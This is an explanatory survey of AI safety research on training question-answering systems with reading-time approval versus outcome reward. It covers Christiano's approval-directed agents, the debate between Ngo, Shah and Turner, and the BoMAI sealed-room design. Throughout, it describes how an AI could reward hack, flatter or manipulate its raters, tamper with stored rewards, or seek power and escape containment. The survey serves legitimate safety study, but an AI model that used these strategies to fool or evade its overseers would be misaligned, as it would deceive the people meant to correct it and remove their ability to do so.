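# Rewarding answers by approval when read or by later outcomes

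## What an answer is rewarded for, and when

A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer, usually as text. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives as typical uses a trader asking for a share price prediction, a doctor asking for help with a diagnosis, and a politician asking which policy would best limit climate change. Although the system only returns answers, it affects the world because people act on them. For example, a saver asks which savings plan to choose, moves her money based on the reply, and a year later has more or less than she would otherwise have had.

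Developers who train the system on rewards have to decide when to score an answer. They can ask someone to judge it on reading it, before the saver acts, or they can wait a year and look at her account. The timing determines which effects of an answer can influence what the system learns to say. Researchers have defended each option as the safer one.

### How rewards select answers

It helps to treat the system as an agent in the reinforcement learning sense, which means only that it chooses actions, here its answers, and receives rewards for them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) models a question-answering system, or "oracle", as an agent whose every possible action is to display a text on a computer screen.

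Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model writes a group of answers to the same question, sixteen in the paper's experiments. Each answer receives a reward, and the training program subtracts the group's average from it. The program then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The adjustment reflects the size of the reward but not why the answer earned it.

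Training can therefore spread a habit that nobody planned. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using scores from a second model that predicted which reply a psychologist would prefer. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These quirks of wording may not have changed what any reader thought. But training would also favour answers that score well because they make the rater overconfident or move a market. If such answers appear among the samples and beat the average score, they become more common, whether or not the system intends the effect.

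Talk of a system's "incentives" is shorthand for this. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent's goal is partly a fiction. After training, the model's parameters stay fixed and it receives no more rewards, yet it still behaves as if it were maximizing the reward it had in training. They defend the fiction as a good way to predict behaviour but concede that it works poorly for some questions, such as how an imperfect system responds to inputs designed to make it fail.

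### Two signals

Reading-time approval is the score a rater gives an answer on reading it, before anyone has acted on it. The rater may be a person or another model, and some papers use the word "overseer". Outcome reward is a score that someone computes from what they observe in the world after the system has given the answer. Write *q* for the question, *a* for the answer, *b* for the rater's beliefs after reading, and *w* for the later state of the world. Then

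approval = A(*q*, *a*, *b*)  and  outcome reward = O(*q*, *a*, *w*).

The answer can affect each function in two ways. It does so directly, as the text being judged, and it can also do so through *b*, because reading it changes what the rater believes, or through *w*, because readers act on it.

The best-known use of approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if answer 1 scores one point higher, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. The reward model then scores answers in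 place of the raters, who could not read the many thousands that training produces.

Anyone judging advice about savings will consider how the plan is likely to turn out, and a careful rater may think years ahead, but her score can reflect only her forecast. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as the "foresight value" of an interaction, which is the benefit to the user that the rater expects given her current beliefs about the world. Those beliefs come partly from the answer, so an answer can earn a better score by recommending a better plan or by giving the rater a more favorable opinion of the same plan.

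Outcome reward does not depend on that forecast, but it requires waiting for the outcome. Everitt and colleagues give the extreme example of asking how to have a healthy climate in 100 years. One could in principle follow the advice for a century and then reward the system, but the training signal would come too late, and everyone would have lived with the advice if it was bad. Shorter waits are workable. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting systems, gives each question a date on which the true result should be available and computes the reward then. A hindsight rating falls between approval when read and outcome reward, because a rater judges the answer after seeing what followed from it, in reality or in simulation. A person may still assign the rating, but it now depends partly on some version of *w*.

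### How far back the credit goes

Developers make a separate choice about how to distribute reward over a series of answers. The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count towards an earlier answer during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the answer at step *i* with

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward at that step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. Setting γ to zero leaves only *r*ᵢ. This is myopic optimization, in which each answer gets credit for its own immediate reward and nothing else.

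What an answer is rewarded for and when it is rewarded are independent choices, and all four combinations exist. They are easy to confuse because approval usually comes at once and outcomes come later.

| | Each answer gets credit only for its own reward | Earlier answers also get credit for later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading-time approval** | A reward model scores one reply in a counselling chat | Every reply in the chat is credited with the average score of all the replies |
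| **Outcome reward** | A forecast earns its score once the event has happened or failed to happen | Every message in a sales chat earns credit for a purchase at the end |

Baldo and colleagues built both systems in the top row. In most of their runs the model wrote one reply to a recorded conversation. In another, a simulated patient wrote back and the model replied again, up to four times, and the mean of the reward model's scores counted for every reply. Suppose that the saver chats with an adviser trained in this second way, and that she does the rating herself. A plain opening answer gets 0.7, and the three answers after it get 0.6 each. An opening that flatters her financial judgment gets only 0.6, but it puts her in a good mood and the next three answers get 0.8 each. If each answer counts alone, training favours the plain opening. If the average counts, the flattering one wins by 0.75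 to 0.625. Nobody has measured any outcome, and still the training rewards a change in the reader. (The counselling run was not a test of this, since the simulated patient did not do the scoring. It produced some of the same habits as single replies did, such as several questions stacked into one.)

The bottom left cell shows that a reward can come after a long delay without having a long horizon. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to forecast real events. The model may use only information available when it makes the prediction, and the forecast is scored after the event has resolved. However long that takes, the reward applies only to that forecast, not to any earlier answer.

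*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) belongs in the bottom right cell. It describes chats that end in a purchase, a completed task or a resolved complaint. The reward is zero until that point, so earlier messages matter only through what they lead to. The method logs a batch of conversations and fits a model that predicts how much reward will follow any reply at any point. It then trains the chatbot on those predictions one reply at a time. This training still accounts for long-term outcomes because each reply's score includes the predicted later rewards.

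Like a far-sighted rater, that predictor looks at a single reply and returns a single number about the future. But the predictor was trained on what customers went on to do, while the rater gives her own expectation. Christiano's approval-directed agents and the method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) both belong in the top left cell. *MONA* explicitly bars approval from depending on an action's observed consequences.

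The horizon matters because of reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. Single-step reward hacking happens within one answer, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken opinion because agreement is rated highly. Multi-step reward hacking needs several steps that earn reward only together. An adviser might first persuade the saver to judge her plan by a monthly report that the adviser itself writes, and then write glowing reports. The first step earns reward only through the reports it makes possible. Under myopic optimization, it gets no credit for those later reports, so training does not favour it. A short horizon does not prevent single-step reward hacking, because agreeing with the user's mistake is rewarded immediately. Its effect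 also depends on what counts as a step. If one very long answer can contain a whole scheme, the scheme can be rewarded even with a horizon of one step.

### What an answer can change

Some results stay the same whatever the system answers, such as the answer key to an arithmetic problem or the outcome of an election already held. When developers train a model to label photographs, people have usually produced the correct labels beforehand, and a checker for mathematical proofs also applies rules set in advance. Baldo and colleagues report that checkable rewards are now standard for mathematics and code but are hard to apply to open-ended work such as counselling. A fixed check can still be a poor one, since a program may pass its tests by recognizing the test cases and returning stored results. But influencing the reader doesn't raise the reward for either that program or an answer marked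 against a key.

A forecast can affect share prices and whether a company survives. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors read the prediction, lose confidence and withdraw, so the company fails and the prediction is scored as fully accurate. *Future-as-Label* describes the events it uses as independent of the model. That is a safe assumption for the path of a storm, but for a company's survival it holds only if the people involved do not act on the forecast. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes to guarantee this by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.

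The problem with the bankruptcy forecast is called a control incentive. A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition, which adds that the system must be able to influence the variable. Under this definition, the incentive exists if the agent's choice of how to affect the variable would change its reward, supposing it could make that choice separately from all its other effects. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, such an incentive is possible only where a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. The paper's example is a recommender rewarded for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions and opinions change clicks, so the recommender may gain by making opinions more predictable. If the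 designers instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, the path through the user's opinions disappears. The diagram shows where an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is.

By this test, the path from answer to reward runs through a reader under both signals. With approval, the path runs from the answer to the rater's beliefs to the score, and the saver's account is not on it. With outcome reward, it runs from the answer to what the saver does, then to her account, then to whatever instrument measures the account. A system under outcome reward could gain from controlling the saver's actions, her account, or the instrument.

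### Three answers to the saver

Suppose a rater reads each answer and immediately scores it from 0 to 1, and the outcome measure is the balance in the saver's account twelve months later, rescaled to the same range. The model produces three answers. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Approval | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: recommends a sound plan and states its modest return and its fees | 0.7 | 0.6 |
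| Overpromising: recommends a poor plan and presents its best year as typical | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Distorting: tells the saver to take out a loan and park the money in the account on the day of measurement | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Under approval reward, the overpromising answer scores highest because the rater believes the promise and the poor balance comes too late to affect the score. Under outcome reward, the distorting answer scores highest, even though the rater found it odd and it leaves the saver with a loan to repay. The honest answer does not score highest under either reward. Both winning answers are single-step reward hacks, so a shorter horizon would not change either result.

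If the model starts by giving all three answers equally often, training on approval at first makes the honest answer a little more likely, because its approval of 0.7 is slightly above the average of 0.67. But training strengthens the overpromising answer far more, and the average rises. By the time half of the samples overpromise and the other two answers make up a quarter each, the average is 0.725 and training has begun to make the honest answer less likely. The same happens with outcome reward, where the honest answer starts just above an average of 0.57 and falls below it as the distorting answer becomes more common.

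With these numbers, a weighted sum of the two scores ranks the honest answer first if approval gets between one half and two thirds of the weight. But a designer has to know already which answer is honest to find that range, and with other numbers the range might not exist. If the overpromising plan had measured 0.5 instead of 0.2, no weighting would have put the honest answer first.

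## Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later helped develop RLHF, proposed in 2014 that an artificial agent should choose each action by predicting how a person would rate it. His essay, *Approval directed agents*, calls the person Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

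chosen action = the *a* with the largest expected V(*a*),

where V(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating. Arthur usually can't be sure what Hugh would say, so it averages over the possibilities.

Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks the action it predicts will bring about some outcome. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, whereas Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best after studying the position, even if that move loses.

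Hugh doesn't have to give most of these ratings. In the easiest case that Christiano considers, Arthur contains a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each possible action, Arthur uses this system to predict how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur makes new predictions for every choice, whereas RLHF uses predicted ratings only to train a model, which then answers without consulting them.

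### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur takes an action only if Hugh would think it good and Arthur can tell that he would. Christiano concludes that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Suppose giving up the queen wins a chess game thirty moves later. Arthur won't play the move if Hugh would still see only a lost queen after hours of study, even if Arthur has calculated the win. It also won't play the move if Hugh would recognize the sacrifice as brilliant but Arthur can't predict that.

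Arthur is still useful even though Hugh could play the game himself. The hypothetical Hugh can use assistants and powerful computers, and can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second. He can also rate smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and by taking many good small steps Arthur could play better than Hugh. And since the real Hugh seldom has to do anything, he can oversee many agents at once.

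In the 2014 essay, the hypothetical Hugh can know almost anything and has the benefit of hindsight. *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year later, requires the rater to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more. His example is an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the agent's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A. A rater with the same evidence and at least as much time to think will also prefer box A, so predicting the rating is as good as predicting where the diamond is, and nobody has to open a box before rating the choice. Choosing the right goal for an agent to pursue for the entire future would take far more wisdom, because it would require judging societies that nobody today can imagine.

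### Why Christiano expects mild failures

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and judges actions superficially, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the error from its designers, who would otherwise change the goal. Arthur has a reason to hide a mistake only if Hugh would approve of hiding it.

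The same reasoning applies to an instruction to shut down. A goal-directed agent may predict that it would serve its users better by continuing to run. An approval-directed agent shuts down if the user would rate shutting down above continuing. The user might prefer that it continue in an emergency, but that would be the user's judgment, based on what the agent knows.

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate what the user would do and systems that learn what the user wants done in the short term, and called them all act-based agents. He thinks even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed. A model that is only roughly right will still lead the agent to ask the user what to do and not to manipulate them, and the user can then correct the remaining errors. Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users,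 which Christiano calls both their common drawback and part of the reason they are robust.

Because of that drawback, a more capable agent is useful only with a more capable rater. Christiano proposes starting with a simple agent and a simple rater and improving both. Arthur can advise Hugh on his ratings, help him design a better rating process, or act as the rater for its own successor. This works only if each rater is willing to hand over to a stronger one and can tell a real improvement from a false one. Christiano thinks it would be fine for the rater to be slower than the agent, even if a person needed days to evaluate a decision that an AI system made in seconds.

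He also sketched a version that he said programmers could already write. The agent takes most actions without review. Occasionally it instead submits a description of an action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1 and can ask other agents of the same kind to look for faults in it. Training favours the actions that would score best if someone reviewed them. Christiano admitted that this system would do worse than the best existing methods in most domains.

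### Approval of the steps inside

Predicting Hugh's ratings takes a lot of computation, and Arthur might organize it around a goal, such as making the prediction more accurate. Arthur would then be goal-directed internally, even though it looks approval-directed from outside. Christiano's solution is to apply the same rule to the internal steps, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. If Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps he approves of should together produce behaviour he approves of.

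This could also protect Hugh from his own errors. Suppose he would rate a confusing answer 0.9, but only 0.2 if he understood it. An agent that only maximizes his rating will choose that answer if it finds it. If the agent's internal steps also need approval, it should not search for such answers, because Hugh would disapprove of the search.

*Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes two ways of organizing the internal steps. Designers can choose every step to raise V(*a*), the rating of the final action, or they can give the *i*th step a separate rating, V*ᵢ*. Christiano prefers separate ratings where they are feasible. But backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts each internal number according to its effect on the final score. Christiano regards this as a crude substitute for separate ratings, and if it is too crude, the system ends up maximizing only V(*a*).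 Approval also cannot determine every step. When a processor copies a number from one register to another, it follows the program regardless of Hugh's opinion.

In 2014 Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts. He doubted that developers could find one by testing candidate agents only on their behaviour, since an agent that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later retracted this and wrote that such a search could probably work.

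### The bridge

Even a rater who makes no mistakes can mislead Arthur by using the scale badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0. Suppose the alternative is to wait for an inspection. Then

expected rating of driving = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99,

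expected rating of waiting = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

When Arthur drives, each of Hugh's ratings correctly identifies the better action, but a fatal crash and a wasted hour count as equally bad on the scale.

Christiano offers two corrections and recommends using both. One is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knew, and give driving a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. With a 1% risk of death and no hurry, driving gets 0 and waiting gets 1, even if the bridge would have held. This requires Hugh to understand what Arthur knew and what possibilities it was considering.

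Hugh can also scale his ratings to the stakes. Suppose he rates driving 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses, and rates waiting 0.999 if the bridge would have held and 1 if it would have collapsed. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.999, so Arthur waits. At these odds, Arthur waits whenever the penalty for a collapse is more than 99 times the penalty for a needless wait.

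### Ratings entered later

In Christiano's hardest case, which is also the closest to current machine learning, Arthur has no definition of approval and learns it only from examples. At each time *t*, Arthur predicts approval*ₜ*(*a*) for every action *a*, takes the action with the highest prediction, and records what it observes next. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including a past action or one that Arthur never took, and Arthur updates its predictions.

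Christiano does not expect Arthur to manipulate Hugh into entering a higher approval rating, even though a clever Arthur will work out that "approval" means whatever number Hugh eventually enters. He does expect such manipulation from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. When a reader asked about the difference, he explained that an action can earn approval under Hugh's existing way of rating, or it can change how Hugh rates. An AIXI that looked only one step ahead would count both effects, whereas Arthur counts only the first.

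Suppose Hugh would normally rate a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, but once flattered would rate them 0.5 and 0.9. A one-step reward maximizer flatters him, because it would get 0.9 for flattery and 0.7 for frankness. Arthur predicts one way of rating and applies it to both answers. If it expects Hugh to be in his normal state, it compares 0.7 with 0.4 and gives the frank answer.

The weak point is Arthur's prediction of Hugh's ratings. Christiano notes that it depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, because Arthur's actions affect what Hugh does later. If Arthur expects to flatter Hugh, it will predict the ratings of a flattered Hugh, compare 0.9 with 0.5, and flatter him. If it expects not to flatter him, it won't, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. Although Arthur never chooses an answer in order to change Hugh, it could still settle into answers that change him.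 The reader who had questioned Christiano imagined an argument that would replace Hugh's values when he read it and make him approve of having seen it, and thought that Arthur would present it. Christiano would not use this version where the stakes were high.

*Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges a related problem with any agent that learns from real ratings. The agent can manipulate the rater only through the actions it shows them, but it may learn to propose actions that distort the rater's judgment as soon as they see them. Christiano reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. The problem is especially direct for a question-answering system, because an operator can review a robot's plan without letting the robot carry it out, but can review an answer only by reading it.

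### When approval equals long-run reward

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that training on approval gives little protection, because an agent trained myopically on approval may still plan far ahead. If the rater approves of actions with good long-term effects, the agent gets more approval by predicting those effects.

His argument rests on an equivalence. Let *s* be the current situation, such as the conversation so far, and *s′* the situation that follows action *a*. Let R be the reward and γ, as before, the discount. The long-run value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

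Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*),

where the maximum is over the next action *a′*. (If *s′* is uncertain, take the average.) Long-horizon training, if it succeeds completely, produces an agent that picks the action with the highest Q. Myopic training produces one that picks the action with the highest approval, M(*s*, *a*). If M equals Q, the two agents make the same choices.

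The argument also works in reverse. Take any approval function M and define a reward by

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s′*, *a′*).

Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation for Q, with M in place of Q. So M is the long-run value for this reward, and a long-horizon agent trained on the reward would make the same choices as the myopic agent.

Take the adviser who can persuade the saver to judge her plan by reports the adviser writes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the conversation has two moves and γ is 0.9.

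| First move | Reward now | Reward for the best second move | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the plan honestly | 0.5 | 0.5, for an accurate report | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| Persuade the saver to rely on the adviser's reports | 0.2 | 1.0, for a glowing report | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.10 |

Long-horizon training favours the scheme, by 1.10 to 0.95, while myopic training on the immediate rewards favours the honest explanation, by 0.5 to 0.2. But myopic training also favours the scheme if a rater's approval equals the long-run values in the last column.

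Now suppose the rater foresees the glowing report and thinks it worth only 0.3. She gives the scheme 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47, and the honest explanation scores higher, at 0.95. Ngo's formula turns her approval back into rewards of 0.2 for the first move of the scheme and 0.3 for the glowing report. A long-horizon agent trained on these rewards would also explain the plan honestly. Only one reward in the table has changed, from 1.0 to 0.3. The protection comes from the rater's low opinion of the report, which both kinds of training can use.

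However, someone has to give the report that low score. If the saver scores each move as it happens, she scores the report after the adviser has persuaded her to trust it, and may well give it 1.0. A rater who scores the first move before the persuasion has worked is better placed to judge it. Ngo accepts that his equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence its own training. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2025), described the remaining condition in an interview about this kind of training: the rater must not think highly of the early steps that make later reward hacking possible.

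Ngo doubts that a useful rater can meet this condition. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and spreads pro-AI propaganda across the later paragraphs. To judge the first paragraph, the rater predicts the rest, reads the propaganda in her prediction, and is swayed by it. She could avoid this by predicting less precisely, but Ngo thinks she then couldn't supervise difficult work. For example, someone who approves a rocket's parts months before assembly has to foresee exactly which nuts and bolts it will need.

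Ngo also thinks that giving up rewards based on observed results is too great a disadvantage. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could reward it for winning. He estimates that the work would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. The rater of an agent that sends emails faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Under myopic training she has to decide at once whether an email was good, whereas long-horizon training would let her give it no reward and wait to see the reply.

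### What the replies defend

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, agreed that myopic training doesn't prevent an agent from planning ahead. He defended the training by arguing that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in reward. He cited a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because its automatic reward allowed this. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling.

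Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. Rewarding it for berries gives it reasons to acquire power and resources, since these help it collect more. But a rater who approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries gives it the same reasons. Shah answered that the rater would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo said that someone designing a reward could penalize this too, if they were as good at noticing it as the rater.

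Alex Turner, who studies why agents seek power, objected that the equivalence holds even if someone assigns approval to actions at random. Ngo's formula still yields a reward that makes the resulting behaviour optimal, but there is no reason to expect random behaviour to be power-seeking. Turner thought that most reward functions favour seeking power, whereas approval would favour it only if many separate judgments fit together. Ngo answered that the judgments are not separate if the rater bases them all on the same long-term aim.

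Every approval function is equivalent to some reward function, but Turner's example shows that this equivalence can't be used to predict which errors are likely. People who write rewards will make different mistakes from people who rate actions, though nobody in the exchange had measured those mistakes. Shah and Ngo eventually traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people usually judge actions that way. Most people reject killing one patient to save five with his organs, and he doubts that they calculate outcomes first. He also assumes that the rater is more intelligent than the agent, and concedes that otherwise the rater would probably have to judge by consequences.

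They also discussed a compromise in which the rater watches a whole series of actions before scoring each one. The agent still gets no credit for later rewards, but the rater now scores each action in hindsight. Ngo objected that if the series misleads the rater about how well things turned out, she will approve of every action that misled her. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should give scores before the agent has taken that many.

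### Searching for the highest rating

Other critics have focused on Arthur's rule of always taking the action with the highest predicted rating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, doubted Christiano's claim that a crude model of people would be safe enough. As Christiano reports the objection, a system that predicts human approval might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, but get the quantity wrong. It might then kill its users because that scored best. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction of human approval, and that the question is how hard it is for a system to notice that. He still thought it easy to predict that people generally don't endorse actions that kill them.

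A system can be right about almost every action, though, and still make a few bad errors. Ryan Carey commented that Christiano's argument works for actions similar to those people normally take, but that an agent searching for the highest score may find an unusual action that the model wrongly rates above all others. Larger searches are much more likely to turn up such errors. If the model badly overrates one answer in 10,000, an agent that picks the best of four random answers will encounter an overrated one about once in 2,500 choices, while an agent that picks from a million will encounter about a hundred in every choice.

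Turner made this his main objection in 2022, two years after defending approval against Ngo. He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, so he gains by finding ways to fool her. Turner thinks Arthur resembles the second child. Using hypothetical ratings doesn't solve the problem, because Arthur can look for actions that would fool a hypothetical Hugh. Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

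Turner expected little trouble where an agent has only a few actions to choose from. But if the agent can write as much as three paragraphs of English, he thought a smart approval-directed agent would find and use texts that fool the rater. Most question-answering systems can write at least that much. Turner did not object to using ratings as a training signal, since a model trained on ratings need not aim for high ratings. His objection therefore applies to Arthur but not automatically to a chatbot trained with RLHF.

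Christiano's earlier writings contain two partial answers. One is to have Hugh approve or reject the AI's internal steps, in which case he would reject a search for ways to fool him. The other is to let the rater consult many AI systems only slightly weaker than the one under review. Christiano thought this could deal with ordinary attempts at deception, because another system could rebut them, but he was unsure about attacks that leave no chance for rebuttal, such as threatening the rater or breaking into the rater's computer.

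Shah questioned whether Turner's alternative was safer, because any agent that plans must rely on part of itself to notice when a plan only appears good, and because training may also instil the wrong values. He imagined a third child, who values doing difficult things that require hard work. This child has no wish to fool his mother, but he keeps enrolling in harder courses and his grades keep falling.

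## An answerer rewarded inside a sealed room

An approval-directed agent chooses each action for the rating that action will receive. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, that plans for the ratings of a whole conversation. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its answers and enters the rewards. The door is locked to keep the rest of the world out of BoMAI's calculations. When the operator opens the door, the conversation ends and its rewards are final.

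The design responds to an old worry that a capable enough reinforcement learning agent could take over the world, give itself the maximum reward permanently, and neutralize anyone who might interfere. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "unambitious" if it has nothing to gain from such power.

### One episode

Each conversation, or episode, has a fixed number of steps, *m*. At each step BoMAI prints a text on the screen, and the operator types a text back along with a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its answers to maximize the expected value of

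*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ,

the total for the current episode. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing. If the operator presses the button to open the door, every remaining step gets a reward of 0 before the door moves. The next episode begins only when an operator comes back and starts it, and the door then locks again.

This is reading-time approval with an optimization horizon of one episode, so BoMAI is less myopic than its name suggests. The adviser that opens by flattering the saver would still earn more reward. But it gains nothing from what she does with her money, because she has to leave the room to do it.

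Cohen and colleagues draw the arrangement as a causal diagram in which no path runs from an answer through the outside world to the same episode's rewards. BoMAI therefore has no control incentive over anything in the outside world. Outcomes can still affect later episodes. If last month's advice failed, the operator may be more sceptical and rate this month's advice lower, but last month's rewards don't change.

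### What the door adds to an instruction

The designers could instead tell the operator to rate every answer on reading it. If each conversation had only one answer and the operator always obeyed, sealing the room would add little. But in a longer conversation, an early answer can raise later ratings through its effects on the outside world. Suppose the saver talks to the adviser at home, and its second reply tells her to open an account that pays a cash bonus. The bonus arrives before the sixth reply, and she is so pleased that she rates the remaining replies higher. This raises the adviser's total even though she rated every reply immediately. A more capable system could use the same route to have her install a program that takes over the ratings. It might also persuade her to ignore the instruction to rate each answer on reading it.

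The door blocks this route even if the operator is disobedient or deceived, as long as no information can leave the room another way. Cohen and colleagues sketch a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box that blocks radio signals. She types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues consider this less of an occupational hazard than coal mining.

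In 2019 Cohen posted an early version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, on a forum and paid prizes for good comments. One commenter would not trust any such room with a superintelligent system, because there might be ways out that nobody has thought of. Cohen accepted that the design is not safe if the room leaks.

### Choosing a model of the world

Even in a perfect room, BoMAI has to learn that outside events can't affect its rewards. It starts with a huge collection of programs, each predicting the operator's texts and rewards for any series of answers. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable program and plans as if that program's predictions were true.

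Two programs can fit everything observed so far but define reward differently. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number that ends up stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two have made identical predictions. But a system that plans with the second program could gain by tricking the operator into starting, after she leaves, a process that alters the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee that the system will behave safely.

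Since observation may never separate the two programs, the design favours one of them from the start. While a program is predicting the events of an episode, it can use only a limited number of memory cells, *ℓ*. Between episodes its memory is unlimited, but it can't output rewards then. Its initial probability is proportional to

β^*ℓ*, with β between 0 and 1,

so each extra cell makes the program less probable. An accurate program can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and work out what happened there once the door has opened. A program in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more memory. If it needs 20 more cells and β is 0.5, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. As long as both programs predict equally well, it never catches up.

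A program could also avoid the penalty by storing information in its internal states. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore penalize states too, counting each doubling of the number of states as one more cell (*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2021).

### The mentor

BoMAI also has to find out which answers earn reward, and an agent that experimented freely might do so dangerously. Cohen commented that a sufficiently curious agent would try killing everyone, just to check that it wasn't "a weird cheat code". BoMAI instead hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses every answer. The probability of doing this is

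min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode about the world and about the mentor's way of answering. With η at 0.5, an expected gain of 1 gives the mentor half of the episodes, and a gain of 0.02 gives her one in a hundred. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only so much to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share shrinks to zero.

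### The theorems and their assumptions

One theorem shows that, with probability 1, any shortfall in BoMAI's expected reward per episode relative to the mentor's eventually disappears. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but they don't prove it. The theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing answers are both among the possibilities BoMAI considers. To satisfy this assumption, BoMAI would have to consider something like every computable world, including a full simulation of this one. No computer could run BoMAI, and the researchers present it as a theoretical model for systems that could be built later.

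The main safety theorem concerns the program BoMAI plans with. A program counts as benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's answers in the same episode. The theorem says that the probability that BoMAI uses only benign programs from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. It further assumes that any program that predicts accurately enough but is not benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate program does. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

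BoMAI's chosen program becomes arbitrarily accurate with enough experience, and if the penalty is severe enough, it very probably ends up using no more memory than the true program. The proof assumes that no harmful program can meet both conditions, so the chosen program very probably ends up not being harmful.

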